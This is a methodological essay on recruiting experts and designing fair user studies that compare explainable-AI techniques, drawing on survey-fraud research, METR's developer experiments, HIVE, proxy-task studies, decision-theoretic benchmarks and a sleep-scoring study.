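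How often people on panels use AI to answer surveys is disputed. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys by itself. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a supplied link is much easier for a program than joining a panel and keeping up a false identity there. Both differ from a person using a chatbot to help with some answers. Rothschild and colleagues declare an interest, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

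The best recent count also comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that researchers at Prolific and several universities checked about 4,800 responses from a range of providers and flagged under 1% as probably not human. They flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, and worse than those chatbots gave when the researchers ran them on the same survey, so they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood declined to collaborate, pointing out that Prolific has a financial stake and has not let outsiders examine its detector.

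In a trial, that detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.4%, so the flagged 1% might all be people. The detection rate is harder to interpret, because the AI surveys came from five systems that ran 25 times each, and a program written to avoid this detector might get past it. The participants also had high approval ratings, which a team recruiting less selectively could not count on.

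For an expert study, people who lie are a greater worry than bots. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use of language models in text-heavy crowd work at nearly a third. A person using a chatbot can pass every check for being human and still know nothing about medicine. Fraud without chatbots is common too. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman, who found that suspected bots were people in other countries with little English, and that people buy and sell Mechanical Turk identities on Facebook. CloudResearch, which builds fraud-detection tools and so benefits from high figures, flagged between 18% and 32% of respondents on three platforms as problematic or fraudulent.

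Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that Prolific has advertised "100% human, ID-checked participants". An identity check can confirm who someone is without showing that they read X-rays for a living. Timed questions gave reasonable protection in 2021, when a cheat had to search the web, but a chatbot can now answer most of them within the limit. A live session is harder to fake, because someone who can't do the job is likely to reveal it within a few cases. Kraft and colleagues, Mansi and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all watched their experts work over a shared screen.

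### Pay and hours

There is no standard fee for experts. Yu and colleagues' experts worked for half an hour unpaid, while Kraft and colleagues' sleep scorers received 300 euros each for a much longer study. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid experienced programmers $150 an hour in one experiment and $50 in the next. At the higher rate, one hour with each of the 48 radiologists in the invented example would cost $7,200, and three hours each $21,600.

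Experts who take part unpaid tend to care about the topic. A good fee also attracts experts who would rather be doing something else, and a comparison needs them too. On an anonymous panel, it also attracts people who pretend to be experts, so a team should verify participants more strictly the more it pays them.

Asking for less time is the other way to widen the pool. In the invented example, suppose a 20-minute version persuaded 40% of the wary radiologists to join, the same share as among the keen ones. The team would start with 48 keen and 32 wary participants. If the wary ones also stayed to the end, the heatmap's average gain would be 3.6 points instead of 4.5, and the study would correctly rank similar cases above the heatmap.

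A shorter task can also change how people use an explanation. Kraft and colleagues had participants score each recording only up to 1 AM, about three hours of sleep per patient, and did not ask for the cause of each arousal. They justify the cut by saying that arousals occur mostly in the first third of the night and that participants started at the beginning of a recording, as they would at work. This seems a fair compromise for measuring how well people spot arousals, but it is less suitable for finding out whether anyone would still open the explanations near the end of a full night's recording, with another patient's waiting. A short session probably makes displays that take a long time to read look more useful than they are, because people have more patience for them in the first half-hour.

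A team can test this by asking only a few participants to do a full-length session and checking whether they use the explanations less as it goes on. If they do, the short version is still useful for comparing accuracy, but the team shouldn't present its reading times as typical of a working day.

### Refusals over AI

Experts' reasons for refusing to take part matter more than how many refuse. Kraft and colleagues write that a significant number turned them down, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that they would be giving away expert knowledge, but they don't say how many. Those who refused were presumably more hostile to AI than the eight who took part.

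METR had the opposite problem. Its experiments measured how AI tools affect the speed of experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI. METR began another in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, but announced in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.

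Selection also affected which tasks entered the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they were holding some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on six and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back those four to avoid having to do them without AI, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%, no matter how carefully the researchers assign the rest.

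Some people also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one developer completed none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looks faster than it was.

METR's estimates suggest a speed-up but are also compatible with none. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These intervals cover chance variation among the tasks that developers submitted, but don't account for the tasks they didn't submit or the developers who didn't take part.

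METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. The argument is good but not conclusive, because it assumes that AI helps most where developers expect it to, and METR warns that developers' estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. A re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), suggests how much selection could be lowering the estimates. When its author filled in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately high values, the overall speed-up rose from about 6% to 20%, though he does not offer this as his best guess.

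The effect of the lower pay is also hard to isolate, because METR cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour while the tools were improving. METR concludes from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. Some of this selection had already occurred in the first experiment. A participant in that experiment writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he too held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

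METR compared AI with no AI, whereas a study that compares two explanations of the same prediction lets every participant keep the model. The difficulty returns when the team adds an unaided condition, which it needs to know whether the model helps at all. Radiologists who have used a detection tool every day for three years may refuse to read without it, or agree and then rush. The difficulty could also return if one of the displays is already part of their software and the other condition removes it.

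METR is considering several redesigns, each with drawbacks. It could set fixed tasks so that developers couldn't hold any back, but they would then be working on someone else's problem. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might get more people to follow the rules. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would remove much of the selection of tasks, but more people would refuse to join and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect. For most expert comparisons of explanations, fixed cases are the obvious choice because the team needs to know the right answers anyway. The team then has to select cases that resemble the real workload, including the tedious ones that experts would most like to hand to a machine.

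### What a recruitment report should state

Readers can judge these biases only if the team reports who declined, dropped out or was excluded. Published accounts are often incomplete. Mansi and colleagues give their criteria and the number of people they interviewed, but not how many they approached or how many refused. Kraft and colleagues give reasons for refusal but no counts. Yu and colleagues report that 15 of their 301 panel participants failed an attention check, but for the experts they give only the final number, six.

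A full report for the invented study would fit in a small table. Here each radiologist used only one of the two displays.

| Stage | Number | Details and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the rule | 400 | Estimated from hospital staff lists |
| Approached | 200 | Members of a digital-imaging group; one email and one reminder |
| Did not reply | 96 | Unknown |
| Refused | 40 | 18 had no time, 12 did not want to work with AI, 4 found the fee too low, 6 gave no reason |
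| Agreed | 64 | 32 for each display |
| Withdrew | 11 | Heatmaps 8 (5 disliked the display, 3 ran out of time); similar cases 3 (ran out of time) |
| Excluded | 5 | Failed the comprehension questions: heatmaps 2, similar cases 3 |
| Finished | 48 | Heatmaps 22, similar cases 26 |

This shows readers that a quarter of the heatmap group dropped out, mostly because of the heatmap, so they will be suspicious if the remaining 22 did well with it. The report should also state the fee, the hours asked, how the team verified expertise, and whether it fixed the exclusion rules before seeing any results. If the team uses snowball sampling, it should report who referred whom and ask each referrer how many people they approached, since otherwise nobody can count the refusals.

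The 96 who never replied are the largest unknown. The team can reduce it by including a one-click question in the invitation that people can answer even if they decline, such as how they feel about AI in their work, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). If those who decline average 2 and those who join average 4, the team knows that its sample leans toward people who favor AI.

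## What makes a task fair to each technique

The task a team gives its experts can decide in advance which technique wins. If the experts are asked what a refused applicant must change to get a loan, a counterfactual contains the answer, for instance that the model would have approved her if her debts had been £2,000 lower. A feature-attribution chart with bars for her debts and her income shows only that the debts counted against her. If the experts are asked which part of an image mattered to a classifier, a saliency map has the same kind of advantage over a set of similar images.

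In each example, everyone answers the same question about the same cases, but the task still isn't fair to every technique. A task is fair if it lets researchers see how useful each technique is for a stated purpose, and if its design doesn't guarantee that any technique will win or lose.

An equitable task also differs from a neutral one, which would favour no technique, whatever the purpose. A neutral task can easily be useless. If radiologists look for fractures so obvious that all of them find every one, no display has an advantage and the team learns nothing about any of the displays.

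The loan question is better than the image question because a researcher can find its answer without using an explanation of the model, by lowering the debts on the application and running the model again. Researchers usually find out which part of an image mattered by computing something very like a saliency map, for instance by covering each region in turn and watching the output. Scoring a saliency map against that result means comparing one map with another.

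### Whether any task can be neutral

Several researchers argue that fairness only makes sense relative to a purpose. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object to studies that ask people which explanation is "better" without saying what it is for. They point out that an engineer looking for a fault in a model may need every detail to be true to the model, while someone making a quick decision may give up some of that accuracy for a shorter explanation. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a specialist meeting held that year, similarly states that a technique can rarely do well on every criterion at once, so researchers have to set priorities for each use.

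On this view, the loan question is fair if the bank wants to help refused applicants. The counterfactual does better because it suits that purpose. The same question would be unfair if the display were for loan officers who want to catch the model's mistakes, since knowing what would reverse a refusal doesn't tell an officer whether the refusal was right.

A team can choose a purpose that suits its own technique. A team that has developed a counterfactual method, for example, will tend to conclude that refused applicants urgently need help. Stating the purpose lets readers see the choice but doesn't stop it from favouring the team's technique. A better safeguard is to have the experts who would use the display state the purpose before they see any of the candidate techniques, and to score an outcome they already care about, such as missed tumours or money lost to fraud.

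Even an honest purpose such as "help analysts stop fraud" leaves open details such as how many of the cases are fraudulent, how long the analysts have and how serious a mistake would be. These details can affect a study's results. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) review contradictory findings in the literature and attribute much of the inconsistency to differences in context and slight variations in how researchers ran their studies.

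### Narrow tasks and broad objectives

To help choose how broad a task should be, Suresh and colleagues distinguish objectives, such as debugging a model or contesting a decision, from the smaller tasks people do to reach them, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or spotting discriminatory behaviour. One task can serve several objectives. Judging reliability, for example, helps a doctor decide whether to act on a prediction and helps a patient challenge it.

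Suresh and colleagues recommend comparing similar techniques on a task and larger systems on an objective. A researcher can swap LIME for SHAP on the same screen, ask fraud analysts which predictions are reliable, and count the right answers. Two whole systems are harder to compare this way. If one lets analysts search for similar transactions and the other lets them change a transaction's amount and watch the output, analysts will take quite different steps with each. Suresh and colleagues would give both groups of analysts the same objective, such as working out how to act on the model's output, and expect to learn mostly by observing and talking to them.

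This advice is sensible for techniques that resemble each other. It has a drawback for whole systems, because conversation helps a team learn how people work but is a poor way to learn whether their decisions improved. A team can also count errors on a broad objective, such as deciding which accounts to freeze, because analysts are right or wrong about each account.

The rule also leaves out a common situation, in which each display shows a single technique but the two share little, such as a heatmap and a set of similar past cases. Comparing them fairly requires a question that is relevant to both displays but that neither answers outright. It helps to know how the displays differ before choosing the question.

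### Same information, different effort

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways in which displays can be equivalent. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy to make from one is just as quick and easy to make from the other. Simon had worked on the idea since the 1970s, when psychologists were arguing over whether people have mental images (*Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?*, 2024).

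A SHAP chart and a table of the same scores are informationally equivalent, since a reader could make either from the other. They are not computationally equivalent, because the longest bar is easier to spot than the largest number in a column of twelve. Larkin and Simon give the example of points on a graph, where people notice a peak or a smooth curve that they would miss in a table of coordinates. They attribute such differences mainly to search and recognition. The facts that someone needs to combine may be far apart in a list, while a diagram often puts them side by side.

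How easy a display is to read also depends on the reader. A chess expert sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner sees only separate squares. Larkin and Simon similarly explain that physics students ignore their professors' advice to draw diagrams because they haven't learned to draw conclusions from them, which makes the diagrams largely useless to them. For the same reason, a heatmap may be easier for a radiologist to read than for a fraud analyst who works with tables all day.

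The distinction helps a team interpret a difference in results. If the team treated both groups alike and analysts do better with a SHAP chart than with a table of the same scores, the cause must be the form. The loan counterfactual and the attribution chart also differ in content, because nobody could work out the £2,000 from the bars, or the reverse. If people do better with the counterfactual, the reason may be what it states, or that they find a sentence easier than a chart. A third condition that puts the attribution into a sentence ("her debts counted most against her, then her income") would help separate these two explanations.

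### Four unlike techniques on one task

The most thorough attempt to put unlike explanations on a common task is a set of experiments by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations. They compared four techniques for image classifiers:

- GradCAM, which adds a heatmap to an existing model
- BagNet, a model that collects evidence from small patches of the image, so that its heatmap is part of how it reaches its output
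- ProtoPNet, which compares regions of the image with prototypes, small patches of training images that it has learned to treat as typical of a class
- ProtoTree, which also uses prototypes but arranges them in a decision tree and asks at each step whether one is present

All four techniques classified photographs of 200 bird species, and the two heatmap techniques also classified everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each of the 19 studies had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk, 950 in all.

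In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks because participants could otherwise have ignored the explanations and answered from what they knew about birds, or about familiar categories such as dogs and lorries.

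The researchers also had to adapt the techniques. ProtoPNet's full explanation of a single prediction has ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. This was too much in pilot studies, so participants saw only which region matched which prototype. The ProtoTree model had 511 decision points, and a prediction could take ten steps. Participants saw the earlier steps already completed and made only the last two decisions, which led to one of four classes. The screens therefore differed between techniques, although the question was the same.

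These are the results for birds:

| Technique | Believed the prediction when it was right | Believed it when it was wrong | Picked the correct class when the model was right | Picked it when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not reported |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not reported |

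With every technique, participants believed more than half of the model's wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues describe this tendency to believe the model as confirmation bias.

The two tasks also rank the techniques differently. GradCAM had a large lead in the distinction task when the model was right. In the agreement task, its users believed right predictions only 5.2 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 19.6 points for ProtoPNet and 18.0 for BagNet. On ImageNet, the order of GradCAM and BagNet in the agreement task was reversed, with gaps of 15.6 points for GradCAM and 1.6 for BagNet.

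Kim and colleagues also asked the heatmap groups which class the model had chosen, and the answers suggest why GradCAM did so well at distinction. GradCAM users answered correctly 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong, so the heatmaps often revealed the model's choice. But when the model was wrong, people shown GradCAM heatmaps did no better than chance at finding the true class. Much of the 71.2% therefore probably comes from people working out the model's prediction when that prediction was right. A radiologist using such a system at work would already have the prediction on the screen.

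ProtoTree's poor result probably had more to do with how it matches prototypes to images than with participants' unfamiliarity with decision trees. ProtoTree's matches between prototypes and parts of the image had almost no correlation with people's judgements of whether the two were similar (0.06). Many people have never used a decision tree, which could make the task unfair to ProtoTree, but Kim and colleagues gave participants a lesson and practice exercises, and participants scored 86.5% when tested on a simple tree.

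Because Kim and colleagues hid the class names, a participant who saw only the model's prediction would have had nothing to go on. They therefore compared each technique with guessing and had no prediction-only condition, so their results can't show what an explanation adds to a prediction. They mention the small groups and the lack of domain experts as limits. The second is more serious than it sounds, because the task is fair only to people who don't know birds. An ornithologist shown prototypes from four species could recognise the right species in the pictures and ignore the rest. If she were shown four heatmaps over the same photograph, she would know the species but have little idea which heatmap went with it, so prototypes would win with experts because of how the task is set up.

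At the end, participants said they would give up the explanations only for a model that was 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk settings and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. They valued the explanations this highly even though the explanations had often failed to help them, which is a reason not to decide a comparison by participants' preferences.

### When a proxy task gives a different answer

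A proxy task stands in for the real task. In the most common one, people predict the model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether predicting the output leads to the same conclusions as making a real decision.

In one study, people on Mechanical Turk saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar plates whose fat content was supposedly available to the AI, and the other listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised. In the proxy experiment, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, they saw the AI's recommendation and decided for themselves.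 Each person saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

| | Predicting the AI's decision (183 people) | Making their own decision (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Which AI most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | not reported | Plates 78%, ingredients 81% |
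| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Plates 40%, ingredients 41% | Plates 63%, ingredients 48% |

Preference and trust both reversed between the proxy task and the real one. The proxy task also didn't reveal that people shown similar plates were much better at resisting wrong advice, the result that would matter most in a hospital. In the real task, people preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer mistakes.

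The finding is narrower than the paper's title. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either experiment, so a team that cared only about overall accuracy would have drawn the same conclusion from both. If we take the averages in the table at face value, the explanation with the higher overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. At one error in four, similar plates lead by about 74% to 73%, but the ingredients would lead if the AI made fewer than one error in six. The explanations were also mock-ups, not the output of a real technique. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

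Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which people have to give the explanation in a proxy task but not in a real one. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding and liked them less. In the real task, participants could skip that effort, and the researchers suspect that many simply followed the advice.

A smaller study gives some support to this account. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that having to talk made people think harder about the explanations. Asking a few doctors to think aloud over a shared screen may therefore make their real task more like a proxy task.

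Experts are too scarce for a team to give up proxy tasks altogether. Liao and colleagues suggest building these tasks around what the real job demands. If doctors need to know when to distrust a model, the researcher could ask them which predictions are uncertain. This is closer to the job than predicting the model's output. Liao and colleagues offer this as speculation and regard the design of such tasks as an open question.

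### Calculating what a display could achieve

Before recruiting participants, a team can identify some of the ways a task will favour one technique over another. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out that people's performance with a display depends partly on how useful the displayed information is for the task. They propose calculating how well an ideal user would perform in each experiment.

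For this the team has to spell out the decision. According to Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, a complete decision problem has these parts:

1. The state, meaning the fact that the person doesn't know, such as whether a transaction is fraudulent.
2. The actions open to them, such as blocking the transaction or passing it.
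3. The payoff, which gives a score to each combination of action and state.
4. The prior, or how common each state is before anyone looks at the case.
5. The signal, which is whatever the person sees, and how it relates to the state.

An ideal user works out how likely each state is, given the signal, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. The ideal user's average score is the upper limit for anyone with the same information.

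A hypothetical fraud team sees 30 frauds in every 100 transactions. Display A splits transactions into two halves, one with 50% fraud and one with 10%. Display B flags 20% of transactions. Of those, 80% are fraudulent, compared with 17.5% of the rest. For simplicity, the example assumes that analysts see only the display.

If all errors are equally bad, the ideal analyst blocks a transaction only when fraud is more likely than not. Without a display, she passes everything and is right 70% of the time. With A, she is right on 50% of the transactions in the riskier half, whether she blocks or passes them, and on 90% of those in the safer half, so her accuracy is again 70%. With B, she blocks the flagged transactions and passes the others, so her accuracy is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 82.5% = 82%.

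Suppose a missed fraud costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1. If the chance of fraud is p, passing a transaction costs 3p on average and blocking it costs 1 − p, so blocking is better when p is above 25%. Without a display, she blocks everything, at an average cost of 0.70 per transaction. With A, she blocks the riskier half, at 0.50 each, and passes the safer half, at 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 each. With B, she blocks the flagged transactions, at 0.20 each, and passes the others, at 3 × 0.175 = 0.525 each.

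| What the analyst sees | Best accuracy, all errors equal | Lowest mean loss, missed fraud costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 0.70 |
| Display A | 70% | 0.40 |
| Display B | 82% | 0.46 |

B does better under the first payoff and A under the second, though neither display has changed. B leaves 14 frauds per 100 transactions among those it doesn't flag, while A leaves only 5 in its safer half, and this difference decides the result when a missed fraud is expensive.

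The ranking of displays A and B changes when a missed fraud costs about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. A is worthless to an ideal user if a missed fraud costs no more than a false alarm. B is worthless if it costs at least about 4.7 times as much, because the user would do just as well to block everything. A team free to choose the payoff could therefore make either display look useless.

The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result behind this in the 1950s. One signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision only if the second is a garbled version of the first, meaning someone could produce it from the first by discarding or scrambling information. A SHAP chart with only its three longest bars is a garbled version of the full chart, so an ideal user could never do better with the short one, although a hurried analyst might. Neither A nor B is a garbled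 version of the other, so each is better for some decisions. No choice of payoff is neutral in general for displays like these, so the best a team can do is use the payoff of the actual job. If that payoff is uncertain, the team can repeat the calculation over a range of payoffs and report where the ranking changes.

The ceiling also helps the team interpret the results. Suppose a missed fraud counts as a loss of 3, and real analysts have a mean loss of 0.52 with A and 0.50 with B. B is slightly better in practice. But compared with no display, A reduced the loss by 0.18 out of a possible 0.30 (60%), while B reduced it by 0.20 out of a possible 0.24 (83%). The team now knows that A contains more useful information than B but that analysts have trouble using it, so a clearer drawing of A might do better than B.

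### Payoffs that nobody stated

The calculation describes the participants' problem only if they know the payoff and have some idea of the prior. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

The fraud example shows how much an unstated payoff can distort results. Suppose the researcher scores accuracy but doesn't tell the analysts, who come from a firm where a missed fraud costs three times as much as a false alarm. Without a display, they sensibly block everything and score 30% accuracy. With A, they block the riskier half and score 70%. The researcher reports that A raised accuracy by 40 points, but analysts who knew that only accuracy counted could have scored 70% without a display by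 passing everything.

Experts are especially likely to bring their own payoffs, because their employers have spent years teaching them the consequences of mistakes. They also bring their own priors. A radiologist who finds pneumonia in one scan out of twenty at work will suspect it too rarely in a study where half the scans show it, unless the researcher tells her the proportion. Even then, her habit may persist, so it is safer to keep the study's payoffs and proportions close to those of the job.

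Hullman and colleagues also insist on judging decisions by what people could have known. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. Likewise, an analyst who passes one of display A's safer transactions has made the right decision even if it turns out to be one of the 10% that are fraudulent.

### When experts can see the case as well

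Real analysts see the transaction as well as the display, which affects how much the display can add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal user, who can extract all the information in what they see, gains nothing from an explanation computed from the case and the model's prediction if they already have both. Real analysts are not ideal users, so such an explanation can still help them, but only by saving them effort, in Larkin and Simon's terms.

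The ceiling is therefore the same for every explanation of the same case, and what varies is how much each one helps people to approach it. Guo and colleagues propose asking three questions in turn:

1. How much could an ideal user gain from the case compared with knowing only the prior? If the answer is very little, no explanation can help much and the team needs a different task.
2. How much of that gain do people already achieve without an explanation?
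3. How much does their performance change when they get one?

They also calculate how much an ideal user would learn from an explanation without seeing the case, as in the example of displays A and B. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, two kinds of explanation by example contained more of this information than LIME or SHAP, but all four contained far less than the X-rays and other patient data. The "human" decisions in that demonstration came from a program that read radiology reports, so the results are weak evidence about doctors.

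Guo and colleagues warn that the display that provides the most information on its own is not necessarily the most useful. A note that the model is often wrong gives no information about whether a particular patient is ill, but it may persuade a doctor to trust her own reading. A bad score on this calculation is therefore not enough reason to drop a technique.

The second question exposes unsuitable tasks most often. Guo and colleagues used it to re-analyse two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal user could have gained, which left plenty of room for help. LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points and examples by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people hadn't already used,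 so the task could hardly have shown a difference between techniques, however good they were. The four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

In the hotel review task, heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points, even though random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake. The calculation can show that a task leaves room for improvement, but not that an improvement came from the information in the explanation.

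Before an expert study, a team can run a pilot in which a few experts work through the cases without explanations. Gaube and colleagues' radiologists, for example, did so well with arrows on the X-rays that no other display could have improved their results by much. A team would learn this from a pilot while it could still choose harder cases. The experts in the pilot will then know those cases, so the team should not include them in the main study.

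## Keeping cases, order and training equal across techniques

With only eight or ten experts, a team usually has to test each expert under several conditions, using different cases for each condition. If a radiologist found a fracture with a heatmap's help and then saw the same X-ray with a written explanation, the team would credit the explanation with the heatmap's effect.

Reusing the same cases across techniques is less of a problem when experts only give opinions. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight physicians from epilepsy departments rated three explanations, one after another, for each of ten cases. No explanation could benefit from easier cases, and the physicians could compare all three directly. This design works well for judging whether an explanation is plausible, but it would be a poor test of diagnostic accuracy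 because a physician who reaches the third explanation has already thought about the patient twice.

When the cases do differ between conditions, a team has to watch for several things that could favour one technique.

| What can differ | How it can mislead | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the cases | Easy cases make any display look good | Show every case under every condition, to different experts |
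| The model's accuracy on them | Displays that encourage people to follow the model look good where the model is right | The same |
| Order | Practice helps whichever condition comes later | Rotate the order |
| Fatigue | Tiredness hurts whichever condition comes last | Rotate the order and spread sessions over several days |
| Training | People use a familiar display better | Test understanding before the first case |
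| Time allowed | Long displays do badly under a tight limit | Use the time limits of the real job |
| Amount on screen | One display gives people more to work with, or more to wade through | Hold the amount constant where the displays allow it |

### The sleep-scoring study

Kraft and colleagues faced most of these problems in their study of eight sleep scorers. The model highlighted stretches of the recording where an arousal probably began. The scorer could accept a suggestion, ignore it or add a new mark.

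The suggestions came with or without explanations, and either from the start or as a later check, after the scorer had marked the recording by hand. Each scorer worked in all four conditions, with a different patient's recording in each. The explanations included a plot of the ten signals that had contributed most to a suggestion. The study took about 5.5 hours per person.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a scorer's marks that are correct with the share of true arousals the scorer finds. If 60% of a scorer's marks are correct and the scorer finds 50% of the true arousals, the F1 score is about 0.55.

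"Correct" here means agreeing with the clinic's original annotations, which were also used to train the model. The later check raised the scorers' average F1 against those annotations from 0.42 to 0.56. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the clinic's marks and the scorers' own unaided marks, and the average F1 against that consensus stayed at 0.57. The model seems to have brought scorers closer to the clinic's way of scoring but not to what the group would have agreed on.

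To compare the conditions, the researchers divided the scorers' F1 by the F1 the model achieved alone on the same recording. This relative F1 was 18% higher with explanations than without (95% interval 9% to 27%). The gain was 30% (20% to 40%) when scorers used the model as a later check and 8% (−4% to 20%) when they used it from the start.

Clinicians mostly use the number of arousals per hour, and explanations did not significantly improve scorers' performance on this measure. Scorers improved on the model's counting error 1.6 times as much with explanations as without, but the interval ran from 0.87 to 2.8.

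Scorers took roughly twice as long with explanations. They liked the explanations, and rated the model's usefulness at 9.0 out of 10 with them and 7.4 without.

### One patient per condition

Kraft and colleagues randomised the order of the four sessions for each scorer. They did not rotate the recordings, so every scorer saw the same patient under the same condition.

| Condition | Recording | Scorers' F1 | Model's F1 alone | Relative F1 | Median minutes |
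|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later check, no explanations | S4 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 |
| Later check, explanations | S2 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 |
| From the start, no explanations | S3 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 |
| From the start, explanations | S7 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 |

Nobody scored S2 without explanations or S4 with them. If scorers did better on S2, the explanations may have helped, or S2 may have been an easier recording. Neither statistical adjustment nor more scorers can separate the two, because no recording appears under two conditions. The published intervals reflect how much the eight scorers differed from each other, but not how much the results might change with four other patients.

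Recordings can differ in how clear the signals are, how well the model performs on them, and who wrote the answer key. About five experts annotated the clinic's data, one per recording, so a condition could look good because whoever annotated its recordings happened to score the way the participants do.

The researchers chose recordings on which the model did about equally well, with an F1 between 0.72 and 0.77 over the whole night. They also used relative F1 because they considered it unfair to compare raw scores when the model does better in one condition than in another. However, they warn that a high relative F1 can simply mean that scorers stayed close to the model's suggestions.

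The conditions were no longer matched because scorers stopped at 1 AM. On the part of the night they scored, the model's F1 was 0.66 and 0.64 in the conditions with explanations and 0.75 and 0.74 in those without. Averaged over the two timings, the scorers' F1 was only about 3% higher with explanations. Most of the 18% comes from dividing by the model's lower F1 in those conditions, which adds about another 15% (1.03 × 1.15 ≈ 1.18).

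How well that division works depends on how closely scorers' results follow the model's. If scorers always reach 80% of the model's F1, relative F1 corrects perfectly for a recording on which the model does badly. But if they reach 0.55 on every recording, whatever the model does and whatever is on the screen, their relative F1 would be 0.55 / 0.65 = 0.85 with explanations and 0.55 / 0.745 = 0.74 without, and explanations that did nothing would appear to give a 15% gain. Scorers presumably fall between these two cases, since they accept some suggestions and also make marks of their own.

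The later-check sessions provide some evidence on this, because scorers first marked those two recordings by hand. On a scale where 1 is a perfect count, their unaided accuracy was 0.72 on the recording that later came with explanations and 0.73 on the other, so the two were about equally hard, at least for counting. That makes the raw difference in F1 (0.59 against 0.52, or 13%) more credible, and the true gain for a later check may well lie between 13% and 30%. When the model helped from the start, scorers' raw results were about 7% worse with explanations.

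Comparing scorers with their own unaided results on the same recording controls for how hard that recording was to begin with. Count accuracy rose by 0.098 after the check with explanations (interval −0.042 to 0.22) and by 0.046 after the check without them (−0.040 to 0.12). This slightly favours explanations, but both intervals include zero, and the model's suggestions may still have been more useful on one recording than on the other.

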